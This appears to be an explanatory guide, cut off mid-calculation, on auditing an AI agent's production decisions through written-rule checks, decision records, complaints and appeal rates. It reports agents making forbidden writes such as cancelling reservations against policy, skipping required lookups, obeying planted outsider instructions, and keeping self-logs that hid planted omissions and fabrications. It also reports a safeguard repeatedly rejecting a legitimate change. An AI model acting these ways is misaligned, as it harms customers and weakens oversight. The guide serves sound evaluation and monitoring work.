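# How to judge whether an AI agent's decisions in production were correct: written rules, later outcomes and stratified human review

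## What counts as a correct decision, and what to record

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by calling software tools to do things like look up an order, read a policy or send a payment. Companies now let agents grant refunds, refuse insurance cover, block card payments and change running software. Each of these is a production decision, a choice an agent makes in live use that grants, refuses, blocks or changes something for a real person or system. Many production decisions end in a write, an action that changes stored data, such as issuing the refund. A refusal may write nothing, so it is easy to overlook.

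Before release, developers can test an agent on tasks with known answers, but in live use there are usually no known answers to check its decisions against. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found coding to be a rare exception, because compilers and test suites check the work quickly. AI agents that handle insurance get feedback late, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

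Even a coding agent's work may have no known right answer to check against when its goal lies outside the code. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a user interface to raise engagement. Nobody directly observes the change's effect on average engagement across the whole population of users, and an experiment provides only noisy evidence of it. In such cases, an operator has to decide what "correct" means before measuring anything, yet about a quarter of the 27 AI product companies that *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed had no explicit evaluation criteria.

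### Three meanings of "correct"

In an invented example, an online retailer's refund agent makes 100,000 decisions in a month, granting 80,000 refunds and refusing 20,000. There are no partial refunds. The retailer's written policy allows a refund for a parcel that never arrived and requires the agent to open the carrier's tracking record before granting it.

A manager who asks whether one of these decisions was correct may mean any of three things. Did the policy allow the decision given the true facts, even if the agent didn't have them? Did the agent check the facts it needed? Did the decision turn out well? For most refunds the three answers agree, so people rarely separate the questions.

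Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came, and the agent refunds them without opening the tracking record. The carrier had lost the parcel, so the policy allowed the refund and nobody suffered a loss. But the agent did not do its job, and it would have paid a liar who sent the same message. Now suppose another customer makes the same claim, and the agent opens the tracking record, finds no delivery scan and issues the refund. Three weeks later the carrier turns up a signed delivery slip. The agent did everything the policy required, but the money went to someone the policy did not cover.

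Auditors of public money have had to classify both cases. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2021) calls a federal payment proper if the right recipient got the right amount and the agency followed the applicable law. If the recipient and amount were right but the agency failed to obtain evidence that a regulation requires, the payment is "technically improper". Skipping a step that no statute or regulation requires does not make a payment improper. A technically improper payment leaves no money to recover, and OMB tells the agency to review whether the skipped requirement is necessary at all. But if an agency lacks up-to-date income data and so pays a benefit on an application that looked correct under every check it could perform, OMB counts that as an overpayment. OMB adds that fraud looks like a proper payment until someone exposes it.

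It makes sense to define an error by the policy and the true facts, and to count skipped checks separately. This definition is unfair as a grade for the agent when the agent had no way to learn those facts. But the retailer also wants to know how much it pays out on claims the policy does not cover, however diligent the agent was. Counting skipped checks separately helps the retailer choose a fix, because many skipped checks call for a change to the agent, while many well-documented frauds call for a change to the evidence the policy requires.

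Where a written rule exists, the outcome of a decision is a poor guide to whether it was correct, because a customer can complain about a correct refusal or become loyal after a mistaken grant. Where no rule exists, the decision's effect may be the only thing to judge. In one example from Cho and colleagues, a code change is correct if it raises the target measure by at least 10 percent without worsening a second one, such as crashes. This standard applies to the expected effect, so a bad change is still incorrect if the target measure happens to rise by chance that week.

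The choice of measure also needs care. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that recorded labels often stand in for something nobody recorded, as when the cost of medical care is used to measure medical need, or re-arrest to measure reoffending. "No complaint received" would similarly stand in for "the retailer treated this customer fairly".

Reviewers won't be able to judge some decisions because the evidence is missing. An operator who counts these as correct makes the agent look more accurate than the evidence shows. OMB puts payments like these in a separate category, called unknown payments. It requires agencies to report them separately from improper payments, then adds the two together when testing whether a program exceeds the legal threshold.

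### Errors by the agent and errors by a check

The refund agent can make a wrongful grant, which gives what the policy does not allow, or a wrongful refusal, which withholds what the policy does allow. Both matter, even though the retailer loses money mainly through wrongful grants. OMB's rules count underpayments as errors too, and an earlier version of the OMB guidance expressly included "inappropriate denials of payment or service".

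The two rates need different denominators because wrongful grants can occur only among the 80,000 grants, and wrongful refusals only among the 20,000 refusals. A rise of one percentage point in the wrongful-grant rate adds 800 errors, while the same rise in the wrongful-refusal rate adds 200. A single error rate over all 100,000 decisions would therefore give the wrongful-grant rate four times as much weight, and a serious rise in wrongful refusals could go almost unnoticed.

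Any method of checking the agent makes mistakes of its own. A false alarm marks a correct decision as wrong. A missed error lets a wrong decision pass. Medicine has a settled vocabulary for measuring both, which Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out in a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. Carried over to agents:

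- share of wrong decisions the check misses = 1 − sensitivity
- share of correct decisions the check flags = 1 − specificity

Bossuyt and colleagues warn that both figures for a test change with the mix of patients and with the definition of the verdict it is compared against. By the same reasoning, a check that works well on lost parcels may work badly on damaged goods.

That yardstick is the reference standard, the best available verdict on whether a decision was correct. Refund decisions have no gold standard, which would be free of error. For the retailer, the reference standard might be the judgement of an experienced reviewer who has the whole file and the carrier's final answer. That judgement can still be wrong, and its mistakes distort the scores of whatever the operator compares with it. If the delivery slip never turns up, the reviewer will judge the fraudulent refund correct,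 and the operator will count a check that rightly flagged it as a false alarm.

Written criteria help. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises having domain experts write them before anyone builds an automated grader, and making them specific enough for two experts to apply independently. For example, "The tracking record contained no delivery scan when the agent paid" is specific enough, but "The refund was reasonable" is not.

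### What each kind of evidence observes

A rule check is a program that compares a recorded decision with a written policy and returns pass, fail or cannot tell. It uses only the record. The retailer can run one on all 100,000 decisions, and it will find the grants for which the agent never opened the tracking record, even where the customer was telling the truth. The fraud with clean tracking data will pass because every field is in order.

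Downstream signals are later events that help show whether a decision was right, such as a staff reversal, a customer complaint, a code rollback or a chargeback (when a bank takes the original payment back from the seller). These events add facts from outside the record, such as the signed delivery slip. But they cover only what somebody noticed and acted on, and they depend on what the agent chose. Guerdan and colleagues discuss this dependence, usually called selective labels, in which an outcome is visible only for cases where the decision-maker made a particular decision. For example, a refund the agent refused can't become a fraudulent payout, so payout losses don't measure how many frauds the refusals stopped.

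In stratified human review, people read a small sample of the files. The operator divides the decisions into strata, groups that it samples at different rates, and draws at random within each. Reviewers can judge what a message means, for instance that a customer who wrote "it never came on Friday" was complaining of a late parcel, not a lost one. The random draw also includes decisions that nobody complained about. Pan and colleagues found that most teams with deployed agents rely on human judgement, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's file is no more likely than the rule check to spot a fraud backed by convincing documents.

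### The decision record

All three methods depend on what the operator stored when the agent acted, and an ordinary log is seldom enough. *Brain API* (2026) compares a full decision record with the log of a conventional admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. The log alone contained enough information to answer two of six questions an auditor might ask afterwards, while the full record contained enough to answer all six. The designers of the full record made the comparison and chose the questions, so the exact score deserves little weight. Still, a log that records only the verdict omits the alternatives and the information needed to re-derive the choice.

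Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The three methods here require recording seven items for each decision.

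| Item | What to store | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen | The order, message and tracking data as they stood when the agent decided | Reviewers judge the agent on facts that arrived later |
| Policy version | The text in force and the clause the agent applied | A rule check tests an old decision against a new rule |
| Tool calls | Each request with its arguments, and each response | Nobody can tell a skipped check from a completed one |
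| Action | The agent's own choice, with any override stored separately | Errors that staff corrected drop out of the error rate |
| Time | When the agent decided and when any write took effect | Nobody can tell a quiet group of decisions from a recent one |
| Linking identifier | A reference that later complaints, reversals and chargebacks also carry | Nobody can match a later event to its decision |
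| Sampling probability | The decision's chance of going to human review | Reviewers' findings do not scale up to the whole month |

Storing the facts an agent saw is harder than it sounds, because databases change. Jarmak therefore rejects a pointer to the "current" state, which will have changed by the time a reviewer looks at it. A snapshot works, as does a reference computed from the content, which no longer matches if the content changes. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem at the news site MSN, where separate processes could update browsing histories and click statistics after a system had used them to choose an article.

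MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place over the system's choice, and Agarwal and colleagues report that typical systems record only the editors' decision. At the retailer, a supervisor might overturn a bad refusal within the hour. If the record then holds only "granted", it omits the agent's wrongful refusal and credits the agent with the supervisor's decision.

The policy entry should identify the specific clauses behind each decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes these clauses in its evidence record so that a policy's author can trace a disputed decision to the wording responsible, which sometimes needs correcting.

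Jarmak notes that when a transcript contains two refund messages, it usually cannot establish whether the tool ran twice or ran once and left two traces. An agent's own log has a worse defect, because it cannot reveal an action it omitted. Cryptographic signatures do not fix this because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside it flagged all 28. The operator therefore needs a second record that the agent does not control, and has to check each record for entries missing from the other. For the retailer's grants, the payment processor's ledger can be the second record. Refusals do not appear in that ledger, so the operator has to compare them with the incoming requests, which should total 100,000.

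The time of a decision shows which policy was in force and how old the decision is. An operator needs the age to work out maturity, the share of the eventual downstream signals for a group of decisions that have arrived so far. If complaints take a month to come in, last week's refunds will look better than last quarter's because their complaints haven't arrived yet.

Those complaints usually arrive through another system, so the identifier has to exist from the start. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the standard arrangement, in which the server that makes the decision generates a unique ID, stores it with the decision and passes it along. The later record of the outcome carries the same ID, so a program can join the two. Matching them afterwards by name and amount will go wrong for any customer with two similar orders. *Data Governance for Generative and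 Agentic AI* (2026) extends this approach to link the action to the change it made, any rollback of that change, and the eventual outcome.

When a link in the records is missing, it may be right not to judge the action either way. Zhao gives an invented case in which an agent's log entry for an email lacks the identifier, and a storage migration has destroyed the server log that should hold the approval. Calling the email a violation would be a mistake, because the missing record does not prove that nobody approved it. Zhao classes the case as "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate fault.

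The sampling probability is the item operators are most likely to leave out, because it describes the review rather than the refund. Its inverse, the sampling weight, is the number of decisions that each reviewed decision represents. Suppose reviewers find two wrongful grants in a stratum where each decision had a 1-in-50 chance of review, and one in a stratum where the chance was 1 in 4. The estimated number of wrongful grants across those strata is 50 + 50 + 4 = 104. The operator could not calculate this estimate without the sampling probabilities.

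When the operator draws the review sample, it should record every decision's probability of selection, including for decisions that aren't selected. Sampling plans change, and anyone reconstructing the probabilities later may use the wrong month's rates. If a group's probability is zero, its errors are left out of the estimate, and only the recorded zeros show that the group went unexamined.

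## Checking decisions against written rules

Companies write policies for people to read, so a program can't test decisions against them directly. Someone has to split the policy into clauses, identify which ones a program can test, write the tests, try them on cases with known answers, and rerun them whenever the policy changes.

### Splitting and sorting the policy

Each clause should contain one requirement that an agent can break without breaking another. The retailer's rule about lost parcels contains two, since it requires that the parcel never arrived and that the agent opened the tracking record before granting the refund. The retailer counts wrongful grants and skipped checks separately, so it needs a test for each.

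A program can test some clauses from records alone, such as whether the agent opened the tracking record. Other clauses need judgement, such as a rule that allows a refund when damage makes a product "unusable". The policy also leaves some questions open. For example, it sets no waiting time before a parcel counts as having "never arrived", so a program can't tell a lost parcel from one that was due yesterday, since neither has a delivery scan. If the retailer sets the limit at ten days after the promised delivery date, a program can test the phrase. Choosing that number is a policy decision, so it belongs to the policy's owner rather than the programmer.

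The share of clauses that a program can test varies widely. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies and wrote exact checks for 16 of them. The other four needed judgement, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, in which researchers had written checks by hand for only 23 rules. Neither share is a good forecast for another company, because Mishra and colleagues designed each policy together with its check, which favours policies that a program can test, and more work might have produced checks for some of the other 65 medical rules.

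Gaps in written rules are easy to overlook because experienced staff fill them from habit. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a way to look for these gaps. A model judge, which is a language model that assesses whether a decision was correct, receives the policy's rules, the facts of a case and the answer key's correct decision. It reports whether the decision follows from the rules, contradicts them or isn't covered by them, and lists the rules the decision needs. The procedure then removes those rules and repeats the check. If the decision still follows, it did not depend on them. The retailer could run this on decisions by its best staff to find unwritten practices. A person should read the results, because a judge that can see the decision may wrongly conclude that the rules support it.

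### Writing a clause as a test

Each test uses up to three parts of the decision record, which are the state before the decision, the agent's action and the state afterwards. The action has to include the tool calls that led up to it, because much of a typical policy governs procedure. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classed as procedural 67 percent of the airline policy and almost all of the retail and telecom policies in tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written rules.

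Here are the two lost-parcel clauses as pseudocode, where `d` is one decision record:

```
check_lost_parcel(d):          # applies to claims that a parcel never arrived

    # State before: did the recorded facts make a refund due?
    if d.order is missing or d.tracking is missing:
        return CANNOT TELL
    due = d.tracking shows no delivery scan
          and d.time is 10 or more days after d.order.promised_date
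          and d.order has no earlier refund

    # Action: did the agent's choice match?
    if d.action is GRANT and not due:   return FAIL   # possible wrongful grant
    if d.action is REFUSE and due:      return FAIL   # possible wrongful refusal

    # State after: did the right amount leave the account?
    if the payment ledger is missing:   return CANNOT TELL
    expected = d.order.price if d.action is GRANT, otherwise 0
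    if total paid under d.id is not expected:   return FAIL
    return PASS

check_tracking_opened(d):      # applies to the same claims, grants only
    if d.tool_calls is missing:         return CANNOT TELL
    if an earlier call returned this order's tracking data:   return PASS
    return FAIL                # skipped check
```

The "cannot tell" result is important because a missing tracking record does not show whether a parcel arrived, whereas a record with no delivery scan is evidence that it did not. If the program confused the two during an outage of the carrier's data feed, it would treat every overdue parcel as undelivered. It would then pass grants of fraudulent claims and flag correct refusals.

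Many programming tools treat a missing fact as false by default. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write policies in Datalog, a logic language that treats any fact it cannot derive as false. One of their rules denies a protected action unless there is an approval, so a lost approval record leads to a denial. Another denies an outgoing email if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data, so the email goes out if the record marking the data as secret is missing. The effect of a missing fact therefore depends on how the rule is worded. A program that must allow or block an action immediately needs a default, but one that measures errors afterwards can mark a case as undecided. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) give each check three possible results: the rule holds, the action violates it,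 or the records are too incomplete to decide.

Each check also needs a version number and a statement of what counts as evidence. *EIO-Agents* (2026) defines 58 checks in this way. One of them tests whether an agent obeyed an instruction planted by an outsider. The planted text is required as context, but only something the agent did counts as proof. By the same reasoning, `check_tracking_opened` should pass only if the agent made the tool call, not if it just wrote "I have checked the tracking".

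### Testing the checks and running them again

A program that always gives the same answer can still be wrong every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security system for agents' tool calls, makes this point about its own rules and recommends three kinds of test. Coverage tests confirm that the test cases exercise every rule. Mutation tests alter a rule on purpose, say from "10 or more days" to "more than 10 days", and confirm that some test case then fails. The third kind uses scenarios written by someone who did not write the rules. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* automates part of this work by detecting rules that have no effect and rules that conflict.

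The known cases must include decisions that the policy permits. Kang and colleagues report that when program-written rules blocked an airline agent's forbidden actions, its success rate rose from 87 to 97 percent on tasks that called for a refusal but fell from 43 to 21 percent on tasks that called for a permitted change. A test set of only forbidden requests would have shown only the improvement.

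The next step after invented cases is to use real ones. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model rereads logged calls that its own checking code flagged as violations, and corrects the code if the flag was wrong, for example because the code relied on a lookup that a later lookup had superseded. This removes false alarms but cannot find violations that the code missed, so the retailer also needs a set of decisions that people already know to be wrong.

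When the policy changes, the retailer should keep judging old decisions by the version in force at the time. It can also run the new version over last month's records to see which decisions would change. For instance, raising the waiting time from 10 to 14 days would turn some correct grants into refusals, and a replay shows how many before the new policy affects any customer.

Replaying takes little computation for clauses that a program can check, but much more for clauses that require a model to read the record. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, reduced this computation by having a model summarise each agent's run once, before anyone has written the new policy, and checking later policies against the summary. On one set of long runs, checking eight policies took about 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 240,000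 for rereading the run each time. Checking only one policy took slightly more tokens than rereading. The summaries lost evidence from message contents and long tool outputs, and simple extraction by fixed rules did better on some policies that forbid a single action. Summaries are therefore useful for a first pass over old records, but the retailer should keep the originals.

### A simple check compared with model judges

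Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how much a very simple rule check can find. The study ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, each a full conversation about one customer's request. They covered 90 airline and retail tasks, with two agent models, four arrangements of safeguards and three repetitions. Im's check uses only two facts, whether the task called for a write and whether the agent made one:

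| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a write | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task called for no write | Forbidden write | Correct refusal |

For refunds, a forbidden write is a wrongful grant and a missed action is a wrongful refusal.

Im compared this check with the benchmark's own scoring, which matches the final database against an answer key, and with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, that judged the transcript. When the model judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that failed the benchmark's scoring.

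To find out which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automated verdicts or the answer key. They assessed whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about whether to write. The sample contained 11 forbidden writes. The simple check caught all of them, but the judge passed them all, even when Im added the policy to its instructions. In one of these episodes, the agent cancelled a reservation against the policy, and the conversation ended politely.

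The definition of a forbidden write guaranteed the check's score of 11 out of 11. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the task called for no write, the agent made one, and the human labels confirmed that this was wrong. The check tests exactly the first two conditions, so it could not have missed such an episode. The judge's failure is more informative because the definition did not guarantee it.

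Human reviewers labeled 53 write decisions as wrong, and the check caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 cases in which the agent failed to make a required write. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected write but got its content or timing wrong. The check does not inspect a write's content, so it would pass a refund paid on the wrong order. It also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 episodes in which the write decision was right.

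A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better but also failed some correct episodes. Without the policy, it caught 34 of the 53 wrong write decisions, but it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes and failed 11 of the 55 fully correct episodes. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden writes but failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Its agreement with the human labels did not differ significantly from the simple check's when it lacked the policy. When it had the policy, it agreed with them significantly less than the simple check did, both on whether the agent had handled the task correctly and on whether the write decision was right. It therefore makes sense for an operator to run a simple check alongside a judge, since the check costs almost nothing to run and makes different mistakes.

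The simple check also requires knowing whether a write is expected. Im took this from the benchmark's answer key and suggests that a live service could specify it for each type of request. That would work for "Where is my parcel?", which should never lead to a payment, but not for refund requests, where a write is right for some customers and wrong for others. The retailer has to work out the expected answer from the facts of each case, as the `due` line in the pseudocode does, and any mistake in those facts or in the clause will carry over into the check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) shows that this can be done on tau2-bench with a policy written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Unguarded agents running on small models made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade.

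### Skipped checks behind correct outcomes

Comparing outcomes cannot reveal when an agent reached the right result without checking the facts the policy depends on. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect these cases using guard code, a short program for each kind of write that fetches those facts and decides whether to allow the write. A system called ToolGuard generates this code from the written policy. For example, the airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the guard for cancellations looks up when the customer booked.

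Guard code normally runs before a write, to block forbidden ones. Rabinovich and colleagues instead replay it on finished conversations:

1. For each write, they run the guard code with the arguments the agent used.
2. Whenever the guard code looks something up, they search the earlier part of the conversation for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
3. If they find neither, the agent acted without the facts it needed. If the final outcome was correct all the same, they count a near-miss.

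A customer's statement does not count as a lookup. In one scenario, a customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels the reservation without opening it. This is the same mistake as refunding a lost parcel without opening the tracking record.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. Near-misses made up 8 to 17 percent of the runs that included a write. They made up 4 to 8.5 percent of all runs, but the higher range is the better guide because a run with no write can't contain a near-miss. In the most common near-miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that it was available. In others, the agent charged or refunded the payment method on the original reservation without checking that it was still valid.

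### Facts that the record lacks

A check against written rules can miss a violation if it lacks the relevant facts. Wu and Gong study "policy-invisible violations", in which a user requests an action that looks normal but breaks a rule because of a fact the agent cannot see. In their example, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a staffing document that the personnel department left there temporarily, and only personnel staff and managers may read it. Nothing in the file's name or in the folder indicates this restriction.

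Wu and Gong ran five models on 120 scenarios, half of them violations, and compared two checkers on the 600 runs. A checker that searched the visible content for things like salary terms and sums of money caught 40 percent of the violations. One that also had access to the organisation's records of people, documents and permissions caught 88 percent. These figures can't be used to predict performance in live use, because Wu and Gong wrote the scenarios to depend on facts missing from the visible content and gave the second checker complete records. They do show that missing facts, rather than poor reasoning, can limit a check.

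The remedy is to list the facts each clause needs, identify the system that holds them, and copy them into the decision record when the agent acts. For the retailer, one such fact might be whether the same household has claimed three other lost parcels under different names. Copying cannot help when no system holds the fact yet. For example, no record available on the day would have shown that the claim was fraudulent, because the signed delivery slip that disproved it only emerged three weeks later.

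### Steps that pass one by one

An agent can follow the rule for each step and still break the policy when the steps are taken together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens and a different test for each.

| Pattern | Example | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | An agent may spend $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. | Keep a running total for the day |
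| Threshold laundering | An insurer sends accounts with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The check sees $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000. | Repeat the check on the final figures |
| Authority creep | Three exceptions on a file require escalation. The file starts with four, separate steps each explain one away, and the last check counts one. | Recount from the original evidence |
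| Context collapse | A series of summaries drops four of five important facts before an underwriter approves the file. | Decide again from the original submission |

The refund agent could fall into the second pattern. It might open the tracking record on Monday, find no delivery scan, wait for the customer to confirm their address, and grant the refund on Wednesday, even though the parcel arrived on Tuesday. `check_tracking_opened` passes because the agent did open the record. `check_lost_parcel` catches the error only if the decision record includes the tracking data as of Wednesday.

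Kurady and colleagues constructed these examples and did not measure how often such violations occur. They acknowledge that the tests can fail. A running total for each customer is wrong if one person has several accounts. If an early step deletes the evidence it dismissed, nobody can count it again. A model that reconsiders whether an exception mattered may make the same judgement as the model that dismissed it. Deciding again from the original submission also costs nearly as much as the original decision, so the retailer would do it only for a sample.

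### Ambiguous clauses and faulty checks

Model judges can be unreliable at applying clauses that need judgement. Mishra and colleagues tested one on their four policies of this kind. On 208 instances, two human annotators agreed with each other almost every time, but the model judge matched their consensus on only 39.6 percent. All of its alarms about missing confirmations in that sample were false. In Im's study, by contrast, the two human annotators agreed less about policy compliance than about anything else, and no automated method did better than calling every episode compliant.

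The retailer can reword the clause to make it exact, for example by replacing "the customer confirmed the refund", which people could interpret differently, with "the customer replied yes to a message stating the amount". If it can't do this without losing the clause's purpose, the rule check should return "cannot tell" and leave the case to human reviewers.

Even a precisely worded rule can be checked by faulty code. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write code to search conversations for earlier lookups, then compared the results with about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Claude Sonnet 4's code matched every label. GPT-5.1-Codex's code also found every near-miss, but only 35 to 41 percent of the runs it flagged were near-misses. Without the hand labels, that code would have put the near-miss rates of two agents at 17 and 20 percent, when the true rate for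 both was 7 percent.

Missing input can make a safeguard fail, just as bad code can. One safeguard in Im's study was a model that approved or rejected each write after reading only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one episode the order's status began at character 950, so the model could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times.

The labels that operators use to test their checks can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for a particular piece of text. When the text was absent, the program recorded "no violation", even if the reviewer's comment described one. It therefore gave that label to a contract without mandatory tax clauses, and an agent that correctly reported the omission lost marks for a false alarm. Wu and Gong had a milder version of this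 problem, as they labelled each scenario in advance and had to change 32 of 600 labels after reading what the models did.

Rerunning a faulty check won't reveal its error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks built on written policies, finds errors shared by the program that generates the reference answer and the program that replays the case, so the two agree on a wrong answer. Having a second programmer write the check independently, using only the policy's text, offers some protection. Nagarajan and colleagues did this for four policies that combine several facts, and the two versions agreed on every label.

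Someone should also read a sample of the flags before blaming the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) classifies each recorded failure as a genuine agent failure, a checker error, a broken task or an unclear case, and only then looks for the cause of the genuine failures. Two models from different companies classified 150 runs. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus a random 30 on which they agreed, since two models can make the same mistake. For failed airline tasks, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) checks first whether the agent broke the written policy, then whether it ignored the customer's request, and only then whether the answer key contradicts the policy. This order makes it harder to excuse an agent by finding fault with the answer key.

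### When the policy is wrong

A rule check cannot detect a mistake in the policy, because it only compares decisions with that policy. The guarantees that Palumbo and colleagues prove for their system assume that the policy expresses what its author intended. Suppose the retailer's ten-day wait is too short for overseas orders, which often arrive two weeks late. The agent would refund thousands of parcels that are still on their way, and every refund would pass the check.

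The retailer will learn of this from a source other than the rules, perhaps from customers who write to say that their parcel has arrived. It should then group such cases by the clause that the agent applied. If they cluster under one clause and the agent followed it, the retailer should change the clause rather than the agent. Replaying past records then shows how many earlier decisions the new wording would have changed. Those decisions were still correct under the old policy, although the retailer may want to put some of them right.

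### What 2,000 flags show

The retailer's checks flag 2,000 of the month's 100,000 decisions as conflicting with the recorded facts: 1,000 of the 80,000 grants and 1,000 of the 20,000 refusals. Skipped tracking lookups go on a separate list.

The checks flag 1.25 percent of grants and 5 percent of refusals. The agent may be worse at refusing than at granting, but the checks may also raise more false alarms on refusals, for instance when a customer withdrew the claim and no clause covers that. Neither figure can be treated as an error rate until someone reads a sample of the flagged decisions.

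For the other 98,000 decisions (79,000 grants and 19,000 refusals), no check found a conflict with the recorded facts. This rules out some errors, such as a grant on a parcel with a delivery scan in a complete record, but it does not show that the decisions were correct. Some decisions passed every check that applied to them, some had checks that returned "cannot tell", and some fell under clauses that have no check. The retailer should report these three counts separately.

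For a claim about an agent to be auditable by anyone, Zhao requires it to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who supplies them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is 98 percent compliant" specifies none of these. The retailer can defend the narrower claim that its named checks found no conflict in 98,000 decisions when applied to that month's records under the policy then in force, with the number of "cannot tell" results reported alongside.

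The 98,000 decisions that passed may still include frauds with clean tracking data and refunds allowed by a badly chosen waiting time. An error rate of 1 percent among them would add 980 errors, and a rate of 3 percent would add 2,940, which is more than the checks could have found even if every flag were right. Running the same checks again would not narrow this range, because they use the same records.

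## Using reversals and complaints as evidence of error

Appeals, complaints and chargebacks can reveal errors that an operator's records miss. For example, a customer who was refused a refund knows that the parcel hasn't arrived, but the retailer's records may not show it. Operators already collect these signals, but the total is not an error count, because many people with a good case never contest a decision and some people successfully contest decisions that were correct.

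### What each signal records

| Signal | Who produces it | Error it can reveal | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned appeal | The person refused, then the staff who hear the appeal | Wrongful refusal | A required document arrives late, or staff reverse the decision out of goodwill |
| Complaint | The person affected | Wrongful refusal, or rude or slow handling | The person dislikes a policy that the agent applied correctly |
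| Reopened ticket | A customer who writes again, or an employee | A problem that the agent marked as solved but did not solve | A new question, or a thank-you, on the old thread |
| Chargeback | A cardholder, through a bank | A refund wrongly refused, or a fraudulent payment let through | The cardholder has forgotten the purchase, or is lying |
| Human override | An employee who sees the decision | Any error the employee recognises | The employee has newer facts, or is wrong |
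| Rollback | An engineer or a monitoring program | A faulty code change | Another change in the same release caused the fault |

An overturned appeal is usually the strongest of these signals because a second decision-maker has looked at the case, whereas a complaint is only an allegation. The complaint rate, the share of decisions that draw a complaint, can mostly reflect complaints about correct decisions. Suppose a service refuses 1,000 customers, 50 of them wrongly. If 30 percent of the wrongly refused customers and 10 percent of the rightly refused ones complain, the service receives 15 complaints about wrong refusals and 95 about correct ones.

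An absence of reversals or complaints is also ambiguous. If employees rarely override an agent, it may be nearly always right, or they may be approving whatever it proposes. If a code change contains a hidden security hole, an engineer has no reason to roll it back until somebody exploits the hole. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures, which standard detection methods miss, in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks. The runs came from two security datasets rather than live use, so they do not show how common such failures are in production.

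One wrongful refusal can produce a complaint, a reopened ticket and a chargeback. The retailer should use the linking identifier in its decision records to count these as one error rather than three.

### Three rates from one set of appeals

For any group of decisions, the number of reversals is a sum of two parts:

```
reversals = W × p  +  C × q

W = number of wrong decisions
p = chance that someone contests a wrong decision and gets it overturned
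C = number of correct decisions
q = the same chance for a correct decision
```

Both p and q depend on the customer appealing and the staff then overturning the decision. So p falls if appealing is hard or if the staff who hear appeals are careless. The chance q is above zero whenever staff overturn correct decisions, for example out of goodwill.

In the month of the example, customers appeal 2,000 of the refund agent's 20,000 refusals, and staff overturn 1,400. Three different rates describe these refusals:

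| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 1,400 reversals ÷ 20,000 refusals | 7% |
| Overturn rate | 1,400 reversals ÷ 2,000 appeals | 70% |
| Error rate | W ÷ 20,000 refusals | Unknown |

The reversal rate equals the error rate if every wrong decision is reversed and no correct one is. Otherwise it can be higher or lower than the error rate. The overturn rate covers only the refusals that customers chose to appeal.

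Staff made 420 of the 1,400 reversals because the customer had sent a new document, such as the photograph that the retailer's policy requires for a damage claim. Those refusals were correct, since the policy did not allow a refund until the document arrived. In the other 980 cases, staff found that the policy had allowed the refund all along. If staff were right, the agent wrongly refused at least 980 refunds, or 4.9 percent of all its refusals.

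This is a floor, because it leaves out any wrongful refusals among the 18,000 that nobody appealed. How far the true rate lies above the floor depends on p, which the appeals data do not reveal. With the 420 correct refusals set aside, W × p = 980, so the error rate is 4.9 percent divided by p:

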